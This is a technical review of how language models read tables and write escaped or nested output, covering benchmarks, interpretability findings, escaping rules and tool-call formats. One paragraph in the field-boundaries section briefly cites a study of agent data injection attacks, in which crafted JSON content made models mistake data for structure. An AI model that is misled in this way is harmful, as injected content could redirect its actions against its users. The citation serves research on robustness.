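They argue that skills like these are the foundation of harder table work. To support this, they fine-tuned two small models on 12,000 synthetic examples, half locating and half lookup, each with its reasoning written out. Average accuracy on four established table benchmarks rose by 14.55 points. But locating accuracy rose by only 1.4 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 2.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, so better locating can't explain much of the gain. Practice in reasoning about tables step by step seems a better explanation. Despite the average gain, Qwen's score on TabFact, which tests whether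 a model can judge if a table supports a statement, fell from 70.0% to 61.3%.

### Does the header count as a row?

In 2023, Singha and colleagues altered tables in various ways to see whether models still understood their structure. In 2024, Sui and colleagues published a set of short questions about a table's size, its corners and the contents of given rows. Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TABVERSE*, adapted these questions and put them to newer models. They wrote each of 629 tables in HTML, Markdown and LaTeX (a typesetting language common in science), and made an image from each version. The contents stay the same, so any difference in scores must come from the presentation.

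The lowest scores come from row retrieval, in which the model must list all the cells of the row with a given number. No open model reached 12%, and neither GPT-5.2 nor Gemini 3 Flash reached 6%. These figures are for images. With the same tables as text, the results look quite different:

| Row retrieval | HTML | Markdown | LaTeX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, text | 84.4% | 25.1% | 3.5% |
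| GPT-5.2, image | 1.7% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, text | 59.9% | 49.8% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, image | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Some models still scored low when given tables as text. The four open models that accept only text scored below 6% in all three formats, and the best open model that also accepts images, InternVL3.5-30B, reached 30.2% on HTML text.

GPT-5.2's fall from 84.4% to 3.5% is too steep to mean that it can't make out the rows of a LaTeX table. It counted them correctly 84.4% of the time, and when Ahsan and colleagues gave it a column number, it named the column in 97.6% of cases. The format greatly affected its accuracy on questions about row numbers but barely changed its accuracy on ordinary questions about a table's meaning, which was 57.4% for HTML, 58.0% for Markdown and 57.3% for LaTeX.

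Row numbering probably causes much of the trouble. The prompts specify that row and column numbers start at 0 in the top left corner, but the row-retrieval prompt doesn't specify whether the header is row 0. In the stock list above, row 1 is the bolts if the header counts and the nuts if it doesn't. A model that counts the header differently from the answer key gets nearly every row wrong, even if it reads the table well.

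Several results from the image tests fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 scored 83.8 points higher on finding a table's first cell when the prompt said to leave out the headers, so without that instruction it was probably giving a header cell. Deleting the sentence about numbering raised its score for finding the value at a given row and column by 52.7 points, from about 19% to about 71%. In the reverse task, giving the position of a value, it got both the row and the column right only about 3% of the time. Ahsan and colleagues also scored the row and column numbers separately, and those scores imply that exactly one was right in about 84% of answers. The right one was presumably the column, since the model identifies columns well elsewhere, and a row number that is always off by one would produce this pattern.

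The explanation is less certain for row retrieval, because deleting the sentence about numbering changed GPT-5.2's score on that task by less than two points. A tally of which wrong rows the models returned would settle whether it applies there. The explanation also doesn't cover every model. InternVL3.5-14B was better at finding values at given positions when the prompt included the numbering sentence, so the weaker models may actually lose track of their position in the table.

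On LaTeX text, GPT-5.2 gave the right number of rows 84.4% of the time and the right number of columns every time, but when one question asked for both, it got both right only 29.3% of the time. Inconsistency about whether to count the header as a row could also explain this gap.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are older than the best models of December 2026, and the prompts told them to answer without explanation, so they could not count rows in writing. The ambiguity about headers will probably remain a problem for stronger models, because the question is unclear and they have to guess too. Anyone who refers to rows by number should say whether the header counts and whether numbering starts at 0 or 1, but identifying a row by something written in it is safer.

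### How models find a cell

Attention patterns suggest why lookup is the easier task. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found two such patterns in the models they examined. In one, the tokens of a cell attend to earlier cells in the same column, which produces slanting lines spaced one table row apart in a plot of the attention weights. In the other, they attend to nearby cells in their own row, especially the row's header. A model with both patterns can find where a row and a column cross. The plots alone don't show whether the model recognizes a column by its regular spacing or by some other sign. If it relies on spacing, it could make the error in the stock list. A simple test would be to leave a separator out of one row and see what happens in the rows after it.

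*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that at least one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tracks row and column numbers. The paper is mainly about how the model predicts line breaks in text. It looks for features, which are recurring patterns of internal activity that respond to one kind of input. In 20 synthetic Markdown tables, one family of features responded to separators in particular rows, and another to separators in particular columns. In larger tables, the internal codes for successive row numbers lie along a curve, and so do those for column numbers. These codes resemble the model's codes for the number of characters in a line much more closely than they resemble the bracket-depth codes in other models.

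Gurnee and colleagues showed that the model uses its character-count features to decide where to break a line. When they replaced the activity for one count with the average activity for another, the model broke the line in a different place. They did not run that experiment on tables, so the row and column features could be present without affecting the model's output. The character-count features also become less precise as the count rises, with each one covering a wider range than the last. If the row features do the same, a model would have more trouble distinguishing row 30 from row 31 than row 3 from row 4. That would fit the poor scores on large tables. It would also fit the better scores in the last row, which a model can identify by the end of the table without using the row number.

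Stronger evidence for a grid comes from prose. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B short passages with several facts about each of several people or things, such as where each person came from and where they now lived. Such a passage can be laid out as a table, with a row for each person, a column for each kind of fact, and a cell for each place name. They numbered the people and the kinds of fact in order of appearance. A simple linear method recovered both numbers from the activity at each place name in a middle layer, and the place names formed a rough grid when plotted on two axes.

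Dai and colleagues then changed the activity to see whether the models depended on the grid. Shifting it one step along the axis for kinds of fact made the original answer less likely and the answer from the next "column" more likely. Disturbing the activity within the grid's dimensions reduced accuracy sharply, whereas disturbing it in random directions had little or no effect. The models therefore use this code to retrieve facts from prose. These results don't show whether they also use it for a Markdown table with 40 rows, but the structure is so similar that it would be surprising if the code played no part in reading tables. The code also depends on order of mention, so if models use it for tables, moving a row changes the internal address of every cell in it, although the facts stay the same.

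In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied how 16 models answered 2,000 questions about tables. In the early layers, the models spread their attention across the whole table. The middle layers concentrated on a few relevant cells, and the later layers strengthened the influence of those cells on the answer. In five of the models, the researchers blocked all attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. Blocking the last quarter had little effect on the models built on Llama, lowering accuracy by only 6.5 points in one case, but the Qwen models lost about the same amount of accuracy whichever quarter was blocked. The sequence of scanning the table, finding the relevant cells and then answering therefore describes the Llama models better than the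 Qwen models.

They also asked whether models have special mechanisms for tables. Earlier research had identified "retrieval heads", attention heads that copy relevant information from anywhere in a text into the answer. Wang, Qin and colleagues compared the 32 strongest retrieval heads with the heads that were most active on table questions and found that the two sets largely overlapped, even in models with extra training on tables. This overlap suggests that a model finds a cell in much the same way as it finds a sentence in a long report, but it is only a correlation, and switching off the shared heads would be a better test.

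Such a general mechanism would also explain why the format matters so little for questions about meaning. HTML tags spread the models' attention more thinly in the early layers than Markdown does, but plots of the internal activity showed the two formats becoming more similar with each layer. When the models answered directly, accuracy was nearly the same in both formats: 62.2% in Markdown and 61.4% in HTML for Qwen2.5 7B, and 57.0% and 58.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. These results are compatible with GPT-5.2's large gap between HTML and Markdown in TABVERSE, because a model can copy the cell that matches a question without using row numbers. It can therefore do well on such questions in any format and still go wrong when asked for row 7.

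### Reordering rows and columns

If models find cells by matching words, the order of rows and columns shouldn't affect their answers to most questions. York has 31 washers wherever the washer row appears. Unlike re-indenting JSON, reordering a table changes the grid a parser returns, but the correct answer to any question that doesn't mention order should stay the same.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, tested this on three sets of questions about small tables, which averaged 10 to 12 rows and 4 or 5 columns. They removed questions that depended on order, then reordered the rows and columns for the remaining questions, always keeping the header on top. Gemini 2.5 rated each answer from 0 to 1 against the reference answer. The losses are therefore drops in this rating, not in exact accuracy, although the ratings agreed well with human ratings on 500 examples (a rank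 correlation of about 0.85).

On questions from WikiTableQuestions, a set based on Wikipedia tables, several models lost around a third of their score when the order was merely random:

| Model | Original order | Random order | Worst order found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
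| TableLLM 8B | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

TableLLM had this weakness despite its special training on table questions. On TATQA, another of the three sets, Qwen2.5 14B's score fell from 0.47 to 0.30 in random order and to 0.24 in the worst order found. Dong and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, and report that the weakness isn't confined to small or open models.

Finding the worst order is hard because even eight rows and eight columns allow 8! × 8!, or about 1.6 billion, arrangements. Dong and colleagues write a reordered table as *P*ᵣ*TP*꜀, where *T* is the original table and the two *P*s are permutation matrices, grids of zeros with a single 1 in each row and each column. They then let the entries be fractions, as long as every row and column still adds up to 1. This lets them search in small steps that each make the correct answer a little less likely, while a penalty pushes the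 fractions back towards 0 and 1. At the end they round the result to the nearest real arrangement. The method needs access to the model's weights and the right answer, so nobody will find such an order by accident. Random order, however, can arise in ordinary use, because a database may return rows in any order unless the query specifies one.

Reordering columns lowered scores more than reordering rows. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the Wikipedia tables, the worst row order lowered the score by 0.11, the worst column order by 0.15, and the worst combination of the two by 0.24. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because moving a row leaves its text unchanged, while moving a column changes the text of every row.

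In one example, the harmful order also reduced the model's attention weights on the row that held the evidence and increased them across row boundaries. The last cell of one row and the first cell of the next are adjacent in the text but unrelated in the grid. This is suggestive, but a single example can't show how often it happens.

Some of the loss may not come from misreading. The original order of a real table carries clues, such as dates that run forward, a total at the bottom, or names in the first column, and scrambling removes them. The filter for order-dependent questions may also have missed some, because it began with words such as "first", "last" and "top" and could have overlooked a question about which team comes next in the list. When Dong and colleagues tried 20 random orders for each question and kept the most damaging one, Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.30, hardly worse than the 0.33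 for a single random order. Most of the damage apparently comes from losing the natural order, and much less from which random order replaces it. Whatever the cause, a model that is right about a table in its original order may be wrong about the same data in a different order.

### Giving the grid back to the model

An obvious solution is to supply the grid along with the text so the model doesn't have to infer it. The idea predates current language models. TAPAS (2020) added row and column codes to the tokens of an earlier kind of model, and TableFormer (2022) adjusted attention according to whether tokens shared a row, a column or a cell. TableLoRA (2025) brought row and column codes to large language models through low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

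Yen, Lin and Tseng (2026), in *DeepTable*, add two things to TableLoRA. The first is a bonus for attention within a row or a column. Ordinary attention turns a table of scores, one for each pair of tokens, into weights. DeepTable adds this term to the scores beforehand:

*S* = α_row *B*_row + α_col *B*_col

The entry of *B*_row for two tokens is 1 if they are in the same row and 0 if they aren't, and *B*_col does the same for columns. The model learns the two α values separately for every attention head in every layer, so one head can specialize in rows and another in columns. Learning the values matters, since the fixed bonuses that the TableLoRA team had already tried lowered accuracy on HiTab, a benchmark of tables with several header levels, from 48.9% to about 41%.

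The second addition is a code for the headers above and beside each cell. If a column headed "2014" sits under a wider heading "years", its cells get the average of the codes for "years" and "2014". Two columns with the same name under different headings then get different codes.

Yen and colleagues report these accuracies on HiTab:

| Base model | TableLoRA | With row and column bonus | With both additions |
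| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek 7B | 46.9% | 52.1% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 74.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.4% | 65.4% | 65.6% |

Averaged over the three models, the two additions together gain 7.4 points on HiTab and 3.2 on WikiTableQuestions, but lose 0.6 on TabFact, where the tables are flat and the answer is only true or false. The HiTab average depends heavily on Llama. For Llama and DeepSeek, Yen and colleagues compared their own runs with TableLoRA's published scores, so differences in training may account for part of the gain. For Qwen, they reran TableLoRA themselves and found a gain of 3.2 points. In a separate comparison on DeepSeek, they measured a gain of only 1.5 points, against 4.3 in the main results. The evidence seems to support an improvement of a few points, but not one of 15.

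The pattern of the gains is more convincing than their size, because they were largest where the task is mainly to match a cell with its headers. With DeepSeek, the row and column bonus helped most on questions that ask for a single cell, raising accuracy by about nine points. With Qwen, the bonus raised accuracy by 1.3 points on tables with one level of column header, 2.5 with two levels and 6.3 with three. DeepSeek scored zero on questions that needed a sum or a division, with or without the additions, because finding the right cells doesn't help a model that can't do the arithmetic.

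DeepTable might also make a model less sensitive to the order of rows and columns. Two cells in the same row are still in the same row after any reordering, so the bonus between them doesn't change. But the row and column numbers from TableLoRA do change, as do the tokens' positions in the text. None of the four benchmarks reorders its tables, so this benefit is still a guess. Dong and colleagues point to more radical designs, such as TabGR, which turns the table into a graph, and TaMo, which gives the model a separate encoder for tables.

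A program must parse the table and give DeepTable the row and column of every token before the model starts. The missing York figure in the stock list would not cause an error, because the parser would have assigned the empty cell to the correct column. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so people who use a closed model can't add an attention bonus. They can instead parse the file first and write the column name beside every value, as in a JSON list of records. This takes more tokens, but the model doesn't have to count columns.

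## Field boundaries and escaped characters

Counting columns correctly requires telling separators from commas inside fields. A CSV parser does this by rule, but a language model infers where a field ends from how the text looks, and some fields contain text that looks like an ending. When a model writes a field, it also has to add the right backslashes or extra quotes, or the parser that reads the output will end the field in the wrong place.

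### How a model expects a field to end

Length is one cue to where a field ends. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct two random strings of equal length between backticks, followed by the start of a third. The model predicted that the third string would end at about the same length as the others, although the prompt did not mention length.

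To find where the model stores the lengths of earlier strings, researchers used pairs of prompts, one with strings of 10 to 24 characters and one with strings of 30, 40 or 50. They recorded the model's internal activity at the two closing backticks in the short prompt and copied it into the same places in the long one. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, nearly as reliably as if it had been given the short prompt. The long strings were still in the text, so the activity at the closing delimiters must encode the lengths of the preceding fields.

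Three attention heads in layer 18 compare the stored length with the current position, and their combined output grows as the end approaches. The representations of length lie along a curve, much like the character counts that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same heads were also active near the end of cells in plain-text tables padded to equal width, and near the end of SHA-256 hashes, which always have 64 digits. Dunefsky and colleagues did not intervene on the heads in the tables or hashes.

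Expecting a certain length should help a model copy columns of fixed-width codes, but if one code is longer than the rest, the model may close that field a character early. The experiment doesn't test this. Its random strings gave no sign of where to stop other than length, so length probably matters less in fields made of words.

Punctuation also gives a model cues about field boundaries, such as a comma and a new key after a closing quote. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested six models on cases designed to make them mistake the content of a JSON field for structure. All six made the mistake, at rates of 31.3% to 43.3%.

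Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested delimiters between the examples in a prompt, not between fields in a data file. Many benchmarks show a model a few solved questions before the real one, and the study changed only the one character between these examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with `@` and 33.0% with `?`.

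These gaps overstate the usual risk, since each compares the best of 30 characters with the worst. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all 30, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark was an extreme case. Still, its average was about nine points below its score with the best character, and Llama 3.1 70B's scores varied at least as much as the 8B version's. Naming the delimiter in the prompt raised Qwen's score by 14.2 points, and a line break worked well without any explanation. Both remedies would be reasonable to try on a data file with unusual separators, but Su and colleagues did not test data files, and their separators divided whole questions, which are much longer than most fields.

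### Escaping mistakes in each format

An escaping mistake can make a parser reject a document, or it can change the data without any warning. The rules of each format determine which of these happens:

| Format | Mistake | What the parser does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JSON | a bare quote in a string, as in `"3" bolt"` | ends the string after the 3 and rejects the document |
| JSON | a single backslash in a file path, as in `"C:\temp"` | reads `\t` as a tab and accepts the document |
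| JSON | `\\n` where the text needs a line break | returns a backslash and the letter n |
| XML | a bare ampersand, as in `Nut & bolt` | reports a fatal error |
| XML | escaping twice, as in `Nut &amp;amp; bolt` | returns `Nut &amp; bolt` |
| CSV | no quotes around a field that contains a comma | splits the field, so later values move one column to the right |
| CSV | a backslash instead of a doubled quote, as in `"3\" bolt"` | ends the field early, then rejects the row or returns garbled text |
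| Markdown | a bare pipe in a cell | splits the cell, so later values move one column to the right |
| YAML | a space and `#` in unquoted text, as in `part: Bolt #4` | treats `#4` as a comment and returns `Bolt` |

(YAML is a format that usually shows nesting by indentation.)

An unescaped backslash in a JSON string causes a parse error only when it doesn't form a valid escape with the characters after it. `"C:\data"` fails to parse because `\d` isn't a valid escape, but `"C:\temp"` parses, with a tab in place of `\t`. The second mistake is only detectable by comparing the parsed value with the intended path.

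Omitting the backslash in Markdown does the most damage to the warehouse record. The unescaped pipe in `Nut & bolt, 3" | zinc` splits the name in two, so `zinc` moves into the Leeds column and the Leeds figure of 40 moves into the York column. GitHub's parser drops the extra cell, which held the York figure of 12, and produces a normal-looking table with three wrong cells.

Some mistakes come from using one format's escaping rule in another, such as JSON's backslash in a CSV field, or XML's `&amp;` in a JSON string, where the parser would return all five characters. A model that has written a lot of JSON might well use backslashes in other formats, but the experiments below cover only JSON and shell commands, so they don't measure how often models make the CSV, Markdown or YAML mistakes.

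### Strings inside strings

A JSON string can hold any text, including another JSON document. A program might store an error message as a JSON string in a log, and a second program might put that log entry inside another JSON string. Each level escapes the backslashes that the previous level added, so the number of backslashes grows quickly.

Each level turns one backslash into two, and puts one new backslash before each quote. Let *b*ₙ be the number of backslashes that stand for one original backslash after *n* levels, and let *q*ₙ be the number that stand before one original quote. Then:

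*b*₀ = 1 and *b*ₙ = 2*b*ₙ₋₁, so *b*ₙ = 2ⁿ

*q*₀ = 0 and *q*ₙ = 2*q*ₙ₋₁ + 1, so *q*ₙ = 2ⁿ − 1

The first three levels look like this:

| Level | One backslash becomes | One quote becomes | One line break becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `\\` | `\"` | `\n` |
| 2 | `\\\\` | `\\\"` | `\\n` |
| 3 | `\\\\\\\\` | `\\\\\\\"` | `\\\\n` |

Each level also wraps the whole text in a new pair of quotes, which the next level then escapes too. Here is `3" bolt` before any escaping and after each of the three levels:

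```
3" bolt
"3\" bolt"
"\"3\\\" bolt\""
"\"\\\"3\\\\\\\" bolt\\\"\""
```

A file with 200 quotes needs 200 backslashes for them at level 1 and 1,400 at level 3.

A wrong number of backslashes doesn't always cause an error immediately. At level 2, a quote needs three backslashes. If a model writes two, the quote ends the outer string, and the parser rejects the document at once. If the model writes only one, the outer parser reads a correctly escaped quote and accepts the document. The inner text then contains a bare quote, which causes an error only when another program tries to parse that text, perhaps much later and on another machine.

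Software avoids the problem by running a serializer once per level of nesting. A model that writes the final text directly has to determine the number of levels before it starts, then escape every quote the right number of times.

### Code inside JSON

Source code was an early test of escaping because it is full of quotes, backslashes and line breaks. In *GPT code editing benchmarks*, from the coding assistant Aider, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 attempted 133 Python exercises and returned their code in several formats. Every version of the models did best when it returned the whole file in a Markdown code block, which needs no escaping, and worse when it returned the file through a function call, with the code inside a JSON string. GPT-3.5 often garbled the function call format.

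Willison (2024), in *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*, reports a later Aider test of four models. The figures are the share of tasks solved, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Code in Markdown | Code in JSON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 | 60.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 60.8% | 57.6% |

Aider also ran the August version of GPT-4o in a strict mode that guarantees valid JSON through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format. The model scored 56.9%, compared with 57.6% without the guarantee, a difference that Willison notes may be chance. Bare quotes and other syntax errors therefore can't explain the whole loss for that model. A valid string may still contain the wrong code, for example `\n` where the program needed `\\n`. Aider's explanation, from the earlier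 test, is that a complicated output format leaves the model less attention for the programming. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

These models are more than two years old and the table is mostly of historical interest, but the basic mistake still occurs. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an agent called Terminus-2, which requires the model to put its keyboard input into a JSON string. In a task to write a small C program, the model wrote `fopen("model.bin", "rb")` into the string without escaping the quotes, so the JSON parser failed and the agent rejected the command.

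The remedy was a repair step that runs after ordinary parsing has failed. It looks for a quote followed by the next expected key or the final brace, treats that quote as the end of the string, and escapes any quotes inside the string. Rather like a language model, it infers where the field ends from what usually comes next. C code that contains a quote followed by a brace could make it end the string too early. The paper gives no success rate for the repair.

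### Errors by the model and errors by the software

The unescaped quotes in the C program were the model's mistake, because the model wrote the JSON itself. The software around a model often adds a layer of JSON or shell quoting afterwards, so a failure can look like the model's mistake even when its output was correct.

*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 56 tasks, each of which asks for one command in Bash, a language for controlling a computer by typed commands. The tasks are in 14 groups of four, with one harmless version and three that contain awkward characters. One task asks for a file with an exact text that includes a backslash, backticks, and single and double quotes. The obvious command fails because Bash treats the words between backticks as a command to run. A program compares the resulting files with the required ones, so any command that produces the right result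 passes.

The experiment on JSON used commands that six models had already written. Li and colleagues first passed each command through a correct serializer and then a parser, which gave back the original command. They then pasted each command between two JSON quotes with no escaping at all. These are the numbers of tasks passed, out of 56:

| Model | Run directly | Correct serializer | Pasted without escaping |
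| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 53 | 53 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 56 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54 | 54 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51 | 51 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 | 48 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44 | 44 | 8 |

The correct serializer did not lower scores, while careless pasting lowered them by 51.8 to 66.1 points. Both runs used the same model outputs, so the software caused the entire loss. The models themselves caused the failures in the first column, three tasks for GPT-5.6-sol and twelve for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and better escaping by the software can't fix those.

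A larger experiment used a second shell instead of JSON. The software put each command in double quotes and passed it to another copy of Bash, as often happens when a program sends a command to a remote machine. Without escaping, the scores of eight models fell by 55.4 to 73.2 points. Scores fell even on the harmless tasks, because ordinary commands also contain quotes and dollar signs. When the software properly escaped each command before quoting it, all 448 results matched those of the direct runs.

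Li and colleagues also told the models in one sentence that the software would wrap the command in double quotes, then asked them for new commands. Six of the eight models recovered 30.4 to 60.7 percentage points. GPT-5.6-sol rose from 30.4% to 91.1%, close to its direct score of 94.6%. Qwen3.5-27B recovered nothing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did slightly worse than before.

The commands that GPT-5.6-sol wrote for the wrapper passed only 55.4% of tasks when run without it. In a test with two kinds of wrapper, the model was told to expect single quotes, and it passed 53 of 56 tasks inside single quotes but only 10 of 56 inside double quotes. The number of backslashes a text needs depends on which parsers will read it, so a model needs accurate information about those parsers to get the number right. A developer who adds a layer without escaping the text or telling the model causes the resulting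 failure.

Sometimes the model and the parser both contribute to a failure. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026) describes a case where Aider expected a file name alone on a line, followed by the code. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a few words of explanation, a stray tag left over from its reasoning, and the name `App.js`, all on one line. Aider took the entire line as the file name and saved the code under it, so the project could not start. The model broke the format, but a simple check on the file name would have caught the error.

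Modern tool calls cause much less trouble than careless pasting. Li and colleagues had six models fill in their providers' shell tools, where the provider's software handles the outer layer. The models passed 85.7% to 98.0% of the tasks, compared with 95.4% to 99.3% when they wrote plain commands. The change ranged from a loss of 10.0 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to a gain of 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.8, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, most of the commands were short, which makes this a mild test of escaping.

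A small pilot found a boundary mistake that better escaping wouldn't prevent. Two models did 18 tasks and passed 25 of 36 attempts when they filled in structured fields, compared with 35 of 36 when they wrote plain shell commands. In the most common failure, the model copied the markers around the requested text into the field along with the text, so the call was valid but its content was wrong.

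Such failures are easy to overlook in Bash as well. In the tests of provider tools and plain commands, between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failed runs returned a success status but left the wrong files behind. To find these errors, a developer has to compare the final content with what the task required, byte by byte if necessary.

### Tools that take plain text

One way to avoid escaping errors is to have the model write plain text instead of JSON. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) announced "custom tools", which accept plain text. It explains that a model writing JSON must escape every quote, backslash and line break perfectly, and that errors become more likely over hundreds of lines of code or a five-page report.

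If a model gets each escape right 99.99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets every escape right in about 95% of files with 500 escapes and about 61% of files with 5,000. Every line break counts as an escape, so a program of a few hundred lines can easily need 500.

GPT-5 nevertheless scored about the same with custom tools as with JSON tools on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. Most of those fixes are short, so the benchmark may have few of the long inputs where escaping goes wrong. OpenAI does not give an error rate for long files. Its current function calling guide still covers both kinds of tool. A custom tool accepts any string, while an ordinary function receives its arguments in JSON.

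A plain-text tool works best when the model has a single text to send. Many tools need several fields, such as a file name and the file's content, and something has to separate them. Some developers therefore put each field between tags and leave the content as it is. With made-up tag names, a call might look like this:

```
<call name="write_file">
<arg name="path">main.c</arg>
<arg name="text">FILE *f = fopen("model.bin", "rb");</arg>
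</call>
```

In a tagged format, the quotes that broke the JSON version need no backslashes. *GLM-4.5* (2025) introduced such a format to reduce escaping, with separate tags for each argument's name and value. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives much the same reason for its own version, which is that multi-line code needs many escapes in JSON, while tags let the model write long passages without nested quotes. The Qwen team also trained the model on several other formats, including JSON.

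Measured benefits are harder to find. The Qwen report includes scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, for an agent with one version that uses XML and another that uses JSON:

| Model | XML version | JSON version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 44.9% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.8% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34.8% | 39.3% |
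| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 34.2% | 36.2% |

Neither JSON nor XML is consistently better. GLM-4.7 scored 7.8 points higher with XML than with JSON, Kimi K2.5 scored 10.6 points lower, and Qwen3-Coder-Next did slightly worse with XML, although its developers argue for tags. The case for tags currently rests more on the arithmetic of escaping than on scores like these. The format a model practised in training may matter more than the amount of escaping, and many of the tasks may involve little text that needs escaping.

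Tool calls written with tags can still contain JSON. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the model writes strings and numbers as they are, but lists and objects in JSON. It therefore has to escape code when a tool takes a list of snippets, but not when it takes a single snippet.

When a developer requires a tool call, a program that serves models can use constrained decoding to force valid JSON. The *glm4 moe tool parser* in vLLM, a widely used serving program, turns this off for GLM models because forced JSON would conflict with their tags. The parser then has to extract the arguments from whatever the model wrote.

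### When the content contains the closing tag

Tags without escaping have one weakness that no amount of accuracy on the model's part can fix. Suppose the model has to write a help page about its own tool format:

```
<arg name="text">Put </arg> after each value.</arg>
```

A parser that stops at the first closing tag returns only `Put` and a space. One that looks for the last closing tag gets this example right, but when a call has two arguments, it reads the second as part of the first. The characters alone don't show which closing tag is the real one. Markdown code blocks have the same weakness, since a file that contains a code block can end the outer block early.

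Real XML distinguishes text from tags by escaping reserved characters in the text, so a literal `</arg>` inside an argument would become `&lt;/arg>`. *GhostShell* (2025), a system in which models control robots through function calls, follows this standard. But C code has many ampersands and left angle brackets, and a model would have to escape every one. Real XML tags also look like the tags in formats whose parsers don't decode escaped characters. If a model writes `&lt;` in one of those formats, those four characters end up in the user's file.

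Another approach is to ignore closing tags inside quoted strings. *RepLLM* (2025), which uses models to reproduce research on computer networks, does this by reading their output one character at a time. This would protect a quoted tag in a program, but not the inner tag in the help page above, which has no quotes around it. A scanner that does this might also treat a lone quote in ordinary text, as in `3" bolt`, as the start of a string and miss the real closing tag.

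A more thorough solution is to use a delimiter that ordinary text can't contain. A tokenizer can reserve special tokens, each with its own number, for particular markers. In *LLMON*, Hind, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) designed a markup language around six such tokens. One of their requirements was that content should never need escaping, and special tokens meet it because software can recognize a boundary by the token's number rather than its spelling. They tested the language on other problems, such as keeping instructions separate from data, but did not measure its effect on escaping mistakes.

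The method works only while the software keeps the token IDs. Once a program has converted the output to plain text, a real delimiter looks the same as ordinary text with the same spelling. The same problem occurs on input if the tokenizer converts text in a user's document that matches a delimiter into the special token. XGrammar, a library for constrained decoding, can match the delimiters of four tool-call formats either as special tokens or as ordinary strings, and it uses strings by default.

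A format could also state the length of each field in advance, as many network protocols do, so that the parser needs no closing delimiter. This works poorly for language models, which would have to choose an exact length before writing the text, whereas software can count the characters before sending them. When Dunefsky and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for sentences of a given length, it was nearly always exact up to ten words and less accurate beyond that.

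A plain-text tool with a single field avoids most of these difficulties if a special token ends the call and the software treats everything before that token as content. A good first test for any format with tags is to ask the model to write a file that contains the format's own closing tag, then compare the saved file with the intended text.

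## Writing nested output with every record in its place

Correct escaping keeps a value intact, but in nested output the value also has to go into the right container, which balanced brackets don't guarantee. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and all of the models' JSON parsed, even at five or more levels of nesting.

### A test that supplies every answer

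In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang and colleagues test placement directly with a task called JSONPlacement. It gives a model a flat list of records and asks for the same records as nested JSON. Each record has grouping fields, which determine its place, and content fields, which the model must copy. Here is a miniature version about schools:

```
{"school": "s1", "class": "c1", "teacher": "Ada", "room": "12"}
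{"school": "s2", "class": "c1", "teacher": "Cho", "room": "20"}
{"school": "s1", "class": "c2", "teacher": "Ben", "room": "14"}
```

The correct output is:

```
{"schools": {
  "s1": {"classes": {
    "c1": {"teacher": "Ada", "room": "12"},
    "c2": {"teacher": "Ben", "room": "14"}}},
  "s2": {"classes": {
    "c1": {"teacher": "Cho", "room": "20"}}}}}
```

The prompt names the containers and shows an example of the structure, so the model has nothing to look up or infer. A short program could do the whole task. A misplaced record therefore means that the model arranged the output incorrectly. In a task that starts from prose, it could also mean that the model misread the text.

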